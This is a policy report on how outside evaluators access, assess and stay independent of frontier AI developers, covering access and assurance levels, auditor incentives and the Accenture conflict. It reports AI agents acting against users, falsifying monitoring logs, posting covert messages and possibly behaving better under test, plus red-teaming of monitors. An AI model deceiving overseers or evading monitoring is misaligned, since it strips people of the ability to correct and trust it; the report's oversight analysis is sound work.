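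Details of the training data help the evaluator decide where to look. If the developer tried to filter out virology papers, for instance, it helps to know roughly how many slipped through. The evaluator should also see how the developer ran its own tests, because a test may not measure the ability it is meant to. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

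Interviews and internal messages add little here, except to show whether the company's own tests gave a worse result. A formal statement from the company may be enough for that. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal ones.

### Claims that a model does not work against its instructions

Tests of the finished model give limited evidence about its tendencies, because it may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. An evaluator therefore also needs evidence from training and from ordinary use inside the company. Checkpoints, reasoning traces and records of what training rewarded can show when a behaviour began and perhaps why.

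Incident logs show what models did when nobody was testing them. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. One confirmed incident refutes the claim that a model never does this, but an empty log is only weak evidence for it, particularly if agents can falsify the log, as some did with their own logs at OpenAI. METR argued on 6 October that developers should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

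Training can also hide a problem. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever it catches the model cheating, and recorded cheating falls by 90%. The model may cheat less, or it may have become better at avoiding detection. An evaluator could test checkpoints from before and after this training for kinds of cheating that the penalty didn't cover, and ask the engineers what else they changed.

White-box access also lets researchers build *probes*, simple detectors that look for signs of lying or deliberate underperformance in a network's internal activity. More documents would not make up for a lack of this access. Charnock and colleagues note that *backdoors*, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, even for an evaluator with the full training data.

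All of this assumes that the developer has made a claim someone can check. As Cotra objected, developers rarely make such claims about losing control of AI. Without one, the evaluator can't say in advance which few records would settle the question. This is a good argument for broad access, because an evaluator limited to a short list of approved documents can only test explanations that somebody has already thought of.

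### Claims that a company follows its own rules

To check whether a company followed its own safety policy, an evaluator needs access to the company's records and staff much more than access to the model. Suppose the policy requires the company to finish certain safety tests before employees start using a new model. The evaluator can compare the date on the test results with the date of the first employee request in the usage logs. If employees used the model first, the evaluator needs to find out who allowed it and why, which may require meeting minutes, internal messages and interviews.

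Brundage and colleagues say an auditor may need, among other things, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates computing power. The computing records could show, for example, that the company had trained a model it did not mention. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, an evaluator might find a model safe and conclude from this that the company is well run.

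Official documents are not enough for this check. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that documentation describes how a developer intended its systems to work and reveals little about how they perform under stress. People who work with a safeguard every day are more likely to know whether colleagues routinely switch it off.

### Access levels for the EU code of practice

The EU code of practice calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards a developer might meet: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. For each standard, Charnock and colleagues propose an access level (AL) that combines access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

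| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | *Black-box*: questions and answers, with the chain of thought, checkpoints, and versions without refusals or filters | *Minimal*: the developer's standing instructions to the model, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, a description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update |
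| AL2, state of the art | *Gray-box*: fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | *Substantial*: details of the model's tools and settings, and of how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | A model far more capable than the last |
| AL3, more innovative | *White-box*: full access to the network's internal activity and to the filters, and a free choice of fine-tuning method | *Comprehensive*: a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and the exact settings of the filters | More than 20 business days | A model whose release depends on the result |

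To check the claim about the virus, an evaluator at AL1 would question a version of the model that doesn't refuse. At AL2, the evaluator could train the model further on laboratory procedures and see whether its answers improved. At AL3, the evaluator could also look inside the network for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Charnock and colleagues count the chain of thought as part of black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat it as gray-box. Two companies could therefore both promise "gray-box access" and mean different things.

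Even AL1's 20 business days, appropriate for most evaluations under the code, are far more than the week or so that evaluators have often had. With a longer period, though, the developer may change the model so much before release that the evaluator has tested something different. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

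The access levels are based on one interpretation of the code and of public information about current practice, and they are expected to change. The scale was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities and suits them well. But even AL3 does not include interviews, internal messages or full incident logs, so an evaluator could have all the access it covers and still not know whether the company follows its own rules.

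### Assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions. Imagine a developer claiming that no model has ever tampered with its monitoring logs:

- *AAL-1* relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report is an example. For the claim about logs, an auditor might test one model for a tendency to tamper and accept the company's account of past incidents.
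- *AAL-2* involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The auditor might read the incident records and ask staff how they decide what to record.
- *AAL-3* takes fewer assumptions for granted than AAL-2, but does not reach the certainty of AAL-4. The auditor might compare the incident records with raw data from the company's machines.
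- *AAL-4* can rule out significant deception by the company. The auditor would need to be able to show that nobody had altered the raw data or hidden a model from the audit.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the most advanced practice at the time and recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and call for research and early pilots.

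A company could give an evaluator a laptop, a desk and thousands of documents, and still keep the one damaging file elsewhere. Even employee-level access doesn't amount to AAL-4 on this scale, because employees can be deceived too. Audit findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, which can happen within days.

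### METR's proposals of October 2026

METR wants evidence on three subjects related to loss-of-control risk, and each requires different access. To judge whether incidents point to something worse, an evaluator needs the transcripts and the records of any training meant to remove the behaviour. To judge whether an agent could cause harm without anyone noticing, the evaluator needs to know what agents are allowed to do and what activity the monitors cover. It also needs to be able to read the relevant code about as freely as the engineers who maintain it, and to have permission to attack the monitors, as METR did in three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI. To measure how much AI speeds up research, it needs test scores for unreleased models and figures for computing power and staff. Developers guard this last kind of evidence closely, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's November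 study.

Private interviews are the most important of METR's 14 October requests for claims about a company's conduct. Another request, disclosure of redactions and limits on access, lets readers judge how far to trust a finding. Without that disclosure, an evaluator might have to publish "we found no incidents" when the truth is "we found no incidents in the records of two teams out of five", which is far less reassuring.

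METR states that its review of 5 November describes every redaction important to its conclusions. But disclosing redactions does not replace access, because a developer could meet this condition while refusing most of what METR asked for, as long as it allowed METR to report the refusals.

### The developers' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum argues that evaluators should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers should protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights. The worry about trade secrets is realistic. Charnock and colleagues note that an expert can work out details of a network's size and design from log-probabilities alone, and that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

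Access also creates security risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful jailbreaks would help criminals. The Forum wants evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive information before they are given it. This condition is fair, particularly since attackers stole a key from METR earlier in 2026.

The most ordinary objection to access is that it takes staff time, and this is perhaps the hardest objection to remove. Staff have to find the records, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power.

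The principle of minimum information works well for a capability test, where both sides know beforehand what the test requires, but badly for an investigation, where neither side knows which records will matter. At OpenAI, the outside team learned how much evidence it was missing only after examining the first transcripts. The principle also gives the developer a strong position if the developer decides what is necessary. Even the Forum, which represents developers, accepts that reviewing a company's whole safety argument requires comprehensive documentation, including the criteria for accepting a risk.

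### Ways to protect what evaluators see

Several technical methods could give evaluators deeper access without handing over the underlying secrets:

- *Remote tools* let an evaluator study a network's internal activity through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- *Secure enclaves* are sealed computing environments in which an evaluator can run a test on a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.
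- *Zero-knowledge proofs* are mathematical proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else. A developer might prove that it had excluded certain documents from training without showing the rest. Such methods need to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations.
- *AI summaries*, which Brundage and colleagues suggest for material too sensitive to share, could tell an evaluator what the material contains. The errors of the agents that summarised transcripts at OpenAI are a reason for caution.

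Contracts and office rules can provide much of the remaining protection for a developer's secrets. A developer can require confidentiality agreements, screen evaluators, keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room, and show them to only some of the evaluation team. It can also issue accounts that expire and record every file an evaluator opens. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets under such terms with financial auditors, potential buyers, and the security testers they hire to try to break into their systems.

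Charnock and colleagues also recommend "least privilege", which means giving each evaluator only the information the task requires. This has the same weakness as the Forum's principle. Accounts that expire and records of what an evaluator opened suit an open-ended search better, because they make misuse easier to trace without narrowing the search. But they also let the developer see what the evaluator is interested in, which could matter if the evaluator is examining the developer's own conduct.

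These protections take staff time to set up, so they strengthen that objection at first. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation. They also suggest following common standards such as AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, so that the two sides have less to negotiate. Employee-level access may also save time, because evaluators who can search a company's systems don't need an engineer to fetch each record.

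### The arrangements on the access scale

The table places the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic on Charnock and colleagues' scale, as far as the published terms allow. Most fit no single level. Apollo may see training data that would belong to AL3, but its published terms do not include white-box access to a model. METR's team at Anthropic probably lacks full white-box access, since that would reveal the architecture, which Anthropic normally withholds. Goodfire's terms come closest to white-box access, because thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire will analyse model internals.

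The scale undervalues the six-day investigation, which produced important findings from transcripts and interviews although the team could not use the main model.

| Arrangement | Access to the model | Information | Time | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-day investigation at OpenAI | None to the main model | Detailed on the attack, little on training | Six days on site | Below AL1 |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably gray-box | Comprehensive, with exclusions | No published end date | AL2, with some of AL3 |
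| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Black-box, with checkpoints | Comprehensive on some agreed subjects | Four months | AL1, with some of AL3 |
| METR at OpenAI | Black-box, with checkpoints | Substantial, for one training run | Not published | AL1 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Black-box | Substantial, on OpenAI's tests | Six weeks | AL1, with some of AL2 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Gray-box or white-box | Not published | Not published | AL2 or AL3 for the model only |

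## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator that can see everything it needs may still write a softer report than the evidence deserves. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that refusing payment doesn't settle the matter, because an auditor with an unfavourable report to publish will still wonder: "Is my business going to dry up?" Independence is easier to judge as six separate questions:

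- *Who chooses the evaluator?* A developer can pick an organisation that it expects to agree with it, and then never needs to put pressure on anyone.
- *Who pays?* An evaluator that lives on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy.
- *Who sets the scope?* An evaluator may report honestly on the agreed subject and say nothing about a worse problem outside it. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a broader complaint of this kind in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). She thinks talk of threats to humanity draws attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI.
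- *Who controls publication?* The public can't act on a finding it never hears about.
- *Who can end the arrangement?* A developer that can send the evaluator home at short notice has influence over every report before that.
- *What other ties exist?* These include other business between the two organisations, shares, friendships, and past or hoped-for jobs.

An evaluator can be independent in one respect but not in another. Banks pay for their examiners but can't dismiss them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI but needs OpenAI's approval for each team member.

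### DeAngelo's argument about future income

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained in *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981) why an auditor might give way to a client even without a bribe. A new auditor spends a lot of time learning how the client's business works, and replacing it would put the client to the trouble and expense of starting again. The existing auditor can therefore charge more than the work now costs it, and expects to do so for as long as it keeps the client. DeAngelo called this surplus a *quasi-rent*. Because the auditor would lose all future surplus if it lost the client, it has a reason to keep quiet about a problem it has found.

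In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, published the same year, she described the main financial reason to be honest. If outsiders discover that an auditor kept quiet for one client, it may lose its other clients as well. In simplified form, the two arguments imply that an auditor gains by softening a report when

*p* × *V* > *d* × *L*

Here *p* is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client, and *V* is the total surplus the auditor still expects from that client. The chance that somebody later discovers that the auditor softened the report is *d*, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose.

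Suppose an evaluator earns a surplus of $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would raise its chance of losing the work by 30 percentage points. Softening the report carries a 10% risk of exposure, which would cost the evaluator $15 million. These figures are invented and ignore interest.

| Further years of work expected | Future surplus (*V*) | Expected cost of a harsh report (*p* × *V*) | Expected cost of a soft report (*d* × *L*) |
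|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $10 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

The evaluator does better by being honest when one year of the relationship remains, but by softening the report when more than two and a half years remain. A longer relationship gives it more future income to lose. Experience may increase that potential loss, since an evaluator that already knows a company's systems can do each year's work more cheaply.

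The pressure on an evaluator depends on the future it expects with the developer. An evaluator in the last month of a contract that can't be renewed can expect no further income from that developer, even if it has worked there for ten years. A long contract that the developer can't cut short also removes much of the pressure, because *p* is close to zero until renewal approaches. Independence is most at risk when the evaluator expects a long relationship that the developer can end at any time.

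The argument identifies an incentive, and people don't always follow their incentives. The American studies of company auditors found no general decline in audit quality when a firm stayed for many years. One possible reason is that the other side of the inequality is large for company auditors, since shareholders can sue them and an oversight board can fine them. AI evaluators mostly face neither threat. A second evaluator that repeated some of their work would raise *d*, and a licence the government could revoke would raise *L*.

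### When the evaluator takes no fee

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator such as METR, which charges developers nothing. Its *V* is the value of future access to unreleased models, internal records and people who can explain them, none of which it can get elsewhere. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators have very privileged access and know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that it comes at a cost.

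An evaluator that cares only about the public can feel this pressure too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it expects to find and publish one serious problem for every year it spends inside a company, and hopes to stay for five more years. If a blunt passage in its current report would raise the chance of losing access by 20 percentage points, including it would mean, on average, one fewer serious problem made public. Softening a few sentences seems minor by comparison, and it may be the right choice once. But the evaluator will face the same choice in every later report, and could soften each one in the hope of being frank later.

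METR has acknowledged making judgement calls with its access in mind, both in its Frontier Risk Report and in the Hugging Face investigation. That doesn't mean it gives way on important matters. In November, for example, it made the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR also has protection that a paid evaluator lacks, because it could lose its access at Anthropic and still pay its staff. Anthropic has advertised METR's access, and would look bad if it ended that access just after a critical report.

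### Where evaluators get their money

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses payment for its risk assessments, and it can't accept donations that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct.

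In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments and incident investigations, among other things. The growth makes it less dependent on any single donor, though with fewer than 50 full-time staff it is still far smaller than the companies it examines.

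METR does accept free use of AI models from those companies, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the providers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its earlier statement about GPT-4 and Claude, also mentioned computing credits. The $400,000 of free use in the OpenAI investigation was less than 1% of the new commitments. METR could probably afford to pay for ordinary use of public models, which would remove an easy criticism, but it could not buy access to a model that a company hasn't released.

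An evaluator's donors and staff can also tie it to the developers it evaluates. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hiring would be hard to avoid entirely, since few people learn how the largest models work anywhere else. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

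Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made a more specific allegation about Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. In *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Protos repeated the claim without verifying it, but also quoted Moskovitz as saying that his foundation holds all the shares and he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's public list of supporters includes neither organisation, but the list is incomplete. Even if the claim were true, the tie would be weaker than a fee from Anthropic, because Anthropic couldn't stop the donations after a harsh report.

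Other evaluators earn money from their work. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million of investment in August. Its investors will want a return, so losing a large customer could hurt it more than it would hurt a nonprofit that has already received donations.

OpenAI's policy is never to tie an evaluator's payment to the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator on a flat fee still wants the next contract. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on the large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

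Freedman's remedy is for governments to license evaluators. Fathom has promoted this idea since June 2025 and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, so he is defending his own proposal. The idea has also made progress in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic had supported both since August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them.

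Anthropic says that pooled or government money should fund evaluation in the long term. But pooled money alone wouldn't make an evaluator independent of a developer that could replace it. The Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment.

### Accenture and its Faculty business

METR's conflicts are mild compared with those of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to test Anthropic's models and safeguards, including by trying to make the models misbehave, and to assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly. It also said that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, but it didn't say how much of its share would go to Accenture.

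Accenture already had a large business built on Anthropic's products. In an earlier collaboration with Accenture and Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic announced training for more than 1,400 Accenture engineers in using its models. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to get more companies using Claude, and that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Accenture also belongs to the Claude Partner Network, a group of consulting firms that Anthropic supports with programmes, funding and staff.

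On the day Anthropic announced Faculty's role, a group of evaluators published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". More than 100 AI researchers signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, and Reuters put the number above 200 in October. According to AFP, the letter set these minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

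- No leading AI company should own or govern it.
- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The signatories also asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The letter does not forbid payment, so Anthropic's direct funding of Faculty is compatible with it if the money doesn't depend on the findings. The problem is Accenture's other business, as Tom's Guide pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AFP's account of the letter gives no threshold for "significant", and Accenture declined to discuss the finances of the December deal, but it's hard to call a programme to train 30,000 consultants insignificant. Evaluators had a commercial interest in a rule that would exclude large consultancies, though the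 rule resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's existing ban on audit firms selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

DeAngelo's inequality shows why the other business matters more than the evaluation fee. Suppose Accenture earns a surplus of $2 million a year from evaluating Anthropic and $50 million a year from helping companies adopt Claude (both figures invented). Over five years it has $260 million at stake. If a harsh report raised the risk of losing all of it by three percentage points, the expected cost would be $7.8 million, more than twice the highest figure in the earlier example. Accenture could lose business even if Anthropic didn't retaliate, because a report that Claude was unsafe could put off companies that might otherwise pay Accenture to help them adopt it.

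DeAngelo's argument about size favours Accenture, which has far more to lose from a scandal than a small evaluator because its other clients need to trust it. Anthropic may also provide only a small share of Accenture's income. But reputation is an imperfect safeguard. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had clients all over the world and still approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company.

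The timing adds to the difficulty. Szkutak (2025) reports in *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership* that Accenture confirmed a three-year term for the commercial deal. If the term began with the announcement, the two companies will be discussing a renewal around the end of 2028, midway through their planned five-year investment in evaluation.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture for the firm's experience. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI in many industries, and that knowing how they use it informs Accenture's approach to safety. This experience could help Accenture find safeguards that fail in ordinary office work, but it is less obviously useful for judging whether a model hides its intentions. Accenture also gained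 it through the same business that creates its conflict of interest.

Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency" of the work as its reason for paying Accenture directly. It had promised embedded evaluators six days earlier, and no pooled fund existed. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators until a better system is in place. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. More evaluators would help address a concern raised by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

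These are good reasons for hiring Accenture to do safety testing, but weaker reasons for presenting the result as independent. Anthropic's own definition of an independent evaluator excludes financial dependence on the company, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives receiving funding as an example of such dependence. Faculty doesn't meet this condition while Anthropic pays for its work.

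The table compares what was public about the two evaluators' positions.

| | METR | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | Anthropic, directly |
| What may it examine? | Risks, incidents and company practices | Models, their alignment and their safeguards; details unsettled in September |
| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Terms unsettled in September |
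| Who can end the arrangement? | Not published | Not published |
| What other ties exist? | Free use of models; former developer employees on its staff | A parent company that sells services built on Claude |

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture could make Faculty's reports easier to trust by publishing how much it makes from Claude, and by giving the people who sell Claude services no role in Faculty's pay, promotions or reports.

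### The companies' attempts to control publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over METR's embedded team.

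One of the sources described two further measures under discussion to stop leaks. Company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. An observer might well prevent theft, but would also make it hard for staff to speak freely. A ban on working elsewhere would be reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make each evaluator dependent on a single developer, which, by DeAngelo's argument, is when an evaluator faces the most pressure. METR later agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies did not impose such a ban on it.

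Reuters' account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, though the companies' replies support part of it. Anthropic said that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

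Reuters also saw a contract of a kind the companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without consent. Technology companies commonly require this of their contractors, but it causes more trouble here because an evaluator's job is to tell outsiders what they don't know. Even METR had accepted some company involvement. On 22 September, shortly before the talks, it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text, according to Tom's Guide, although METR approved the final version.

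The companies also had an unusual amount to lose from bad publicity that autumn. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight while seeking new capital and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Both replies are fair, but a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer that an evaluator not publish its findings just before the company's shares go on sale.

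Anthropic keeps approval over new evaluators' reports on the grounds that they first need to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship with it. A new evaluator may misread what it finds, but Anthropic could comment on drafts or publish a reply. If Anthropic must approve reports, evaluators have to earn the freedom to publish by getting on well with the company. SecureBio, for instance, has a reason to be agreeable in its current review, because Anthropic will consider afterwards whether to broaden SecureBio's rights.

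## Continuing arrangements compared with one-off investigations

A continuing arrangement takes up far more of an evaluator's staff than a one-off investigation, and gives the evaluator more to lose if the developer ends it. Advocates of continuing arrangements therefore need to show that they find things an investigation would miss. METR (2026) wrote in a June progress report to its supporters that assessing a whole company periodically seemed much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessing one model at its release. OpenAI has argued that "sustained relationships" with outside testers help everyone stay ahead of new risks. Both organisations take part in such arrangements, and neither was comparing them with an investigation after an incident. The case for continuing arrangements over such investigations rests on five claims.

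### An evaluator needs time to learn how a company works

The Hugging Face investigators did not learn how OpenAI had selected their transcripts until their second visit. A month before the investigation, METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Familiarity with the model evidently did not help the team see where the gaps in the records were.

The study of research acceleration at Anthropic took much longer. METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, although METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for most of a year. But the study had a single question and an end date, so it supports longer investigations as much as permanent ones.

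A continuing arrangement saves time because the evaluator has to learn the company's systems only once. Suppose a team needs four weeks to do that and two weeks to answer each question. Five new teams answering one question each would need 30 weeks of work in total, while one returning team would need 14 to answer all five. The saving shrinks if the company keeps rebuilding its systems or the evaluator's staff leave.

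### Terms agreed in advance avoid bargaining in a crisis

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and agreed terms with METR nine days later. Those terms gave OpenAI wide control over the scope of the investigation and the redactions. A developer has the most to hide during a crisis, and an outside evaluator has little bargaining power beyond threatening to refuse the work.

A contract signed before an incident helps only if it covers that incident. Apollo Research's contract with OpenAI covers four claims about subversion, so Apollo would probably need a new agreement before it could examine a break-in at another company. METR's terms at Anthropic are much broader but exclude legally privileged material, which a company's lawyers produce a lot of after a serious incident.

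Agreeing on terms in advance saves time but doesn't reliably produce better terms, because a crisis can also strengthen the outside evaluators' position. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators in September, after incidents that summer. An evaluator that had fixed its terms with Anthropic in early 2026 might have been stuck with the veto Anthropic then held.

### Near misses and slow changes show only to someone who is there

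In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited an OpenAI employee quoted in Time magazine as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. An evaluator working at OpenAI might have heard about these incidents from colleagues, but outsiders who didn't know about them could hardly ask for an investigation.

Senator Blumenthal also asked how OpenAI had overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. OpenAI's staff missed them despite being there the whole time, just as Anthropic missed the January break-in in its first search. An embedded evaluator can learn quickly about problems that employees already discuss, but it has no special advantage in finding problems that nobody has noticed unless it runs its own searches.

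A gradual change may never produce an event that prompts an investigation. Anthropic's acceleration, for example, was much harder to see without the scores of its internal models, and published estimates of it were changing quickly. thezvi notes that a system card had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR put it at 1.9. Still, a study METR began in August detected a change from the previous October, because Anthropic had kept its old scores. An outsider can reconstruct a slow change afterwards if the developer keeps good records and somebody thinks to ask for them.

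### Models change faster than outsiders can arrange separate engagements

METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report covered models as they stood on 15 July. METR published them 97 and 113 days later. In the meantime, it evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Contract negotiations probably caused little of this delay, since METR and Anthropic had worked together for a year. Most of the time presumably went on reading, asking questions and writing. Negotiation was also the shorter stage after the Hugging Face attack, when the two sides took nine days to agree terms and the team took four weeks to publish. A standing contract removes only the delay from negotiation.

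Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the audit method to how quickly the subject changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. They would review major releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use continuous automated monitoring for anything that changes quickly, such as a system's configuration. An automated test that runs on every new version needs permanent access, which is a good reason for a standing technical connection but a weaker reason for stationing people at the company.

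### An evaluator who returns can check earlier promises

According to TechSpot, OpenAI promised stronger isolation for its agents after the attack. The August investigators had no right to come back and test that isolation. An evaluator with standing access could try to break it every few months and report whether it held.

A different evaluator could check whether a developer had fixed its weaknesses if the first had published exactly what was wrong, but such details can help attackers. Only OpenAI received the full report on METR and Redwood's attack on its monitoring, so few other outsiders could check whether it had fixed every weakness. METR's list of updates includes one such exercise at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, with no repeat at either, so the benefit of having the same evaluator return is still largely unproven.

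### The August investigation with an evaluator already inside

Suppose that OpenAI had signed an agreement in spring 2026 like the one Anthropic made with METR in October, and that six evaluators were working at OpenAI in July.

Outside evaluators probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. The Decoder points out that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. The evaluators would have had much the same tools as OpenAI's staff. They might have warned beforehand that many of the ExploitGym exercises were unsolvable, but that is a guess.

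Under a continuing arrangement, the evaluators could have begun reading transcripts on 20 July, nine days before the real team did. If they had published on 26 August, like the real team, they would have had up to 28 working days, compared with the real team's six days on site. They could have searched for every agent that had used the message board, as OpenAI did for the third visit, and might have had the fuller set of transcripts within the first week.

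| Limit of the August investigation | Would a continuing arrangement have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Late start | Yes, because the terms would already have existed |
| Six days on site, by invitation | Yes, for as long as the contract lasted |
| Early transcripts that covered less than a third of the relevant activity | Mostly, because the evaluators could have searched the records themselves |
| Questions and dates that OpenAI limited | Only if the standing agreement had a broad scope |
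| OpenAI's redaction rights | No, because these depend on the publication terms |
| No access to the main model | No, because OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either |
| Reliance on AI analysts | No, though more time would have allowed more checking |

Evaluators who had worked with the main model before July might at least have had earlier test results to compare with the attack. But better redaction terms don't require a long contract. OpenAI could have offered the same terms METR had with Anthropic in October, even for a six-day investigation.

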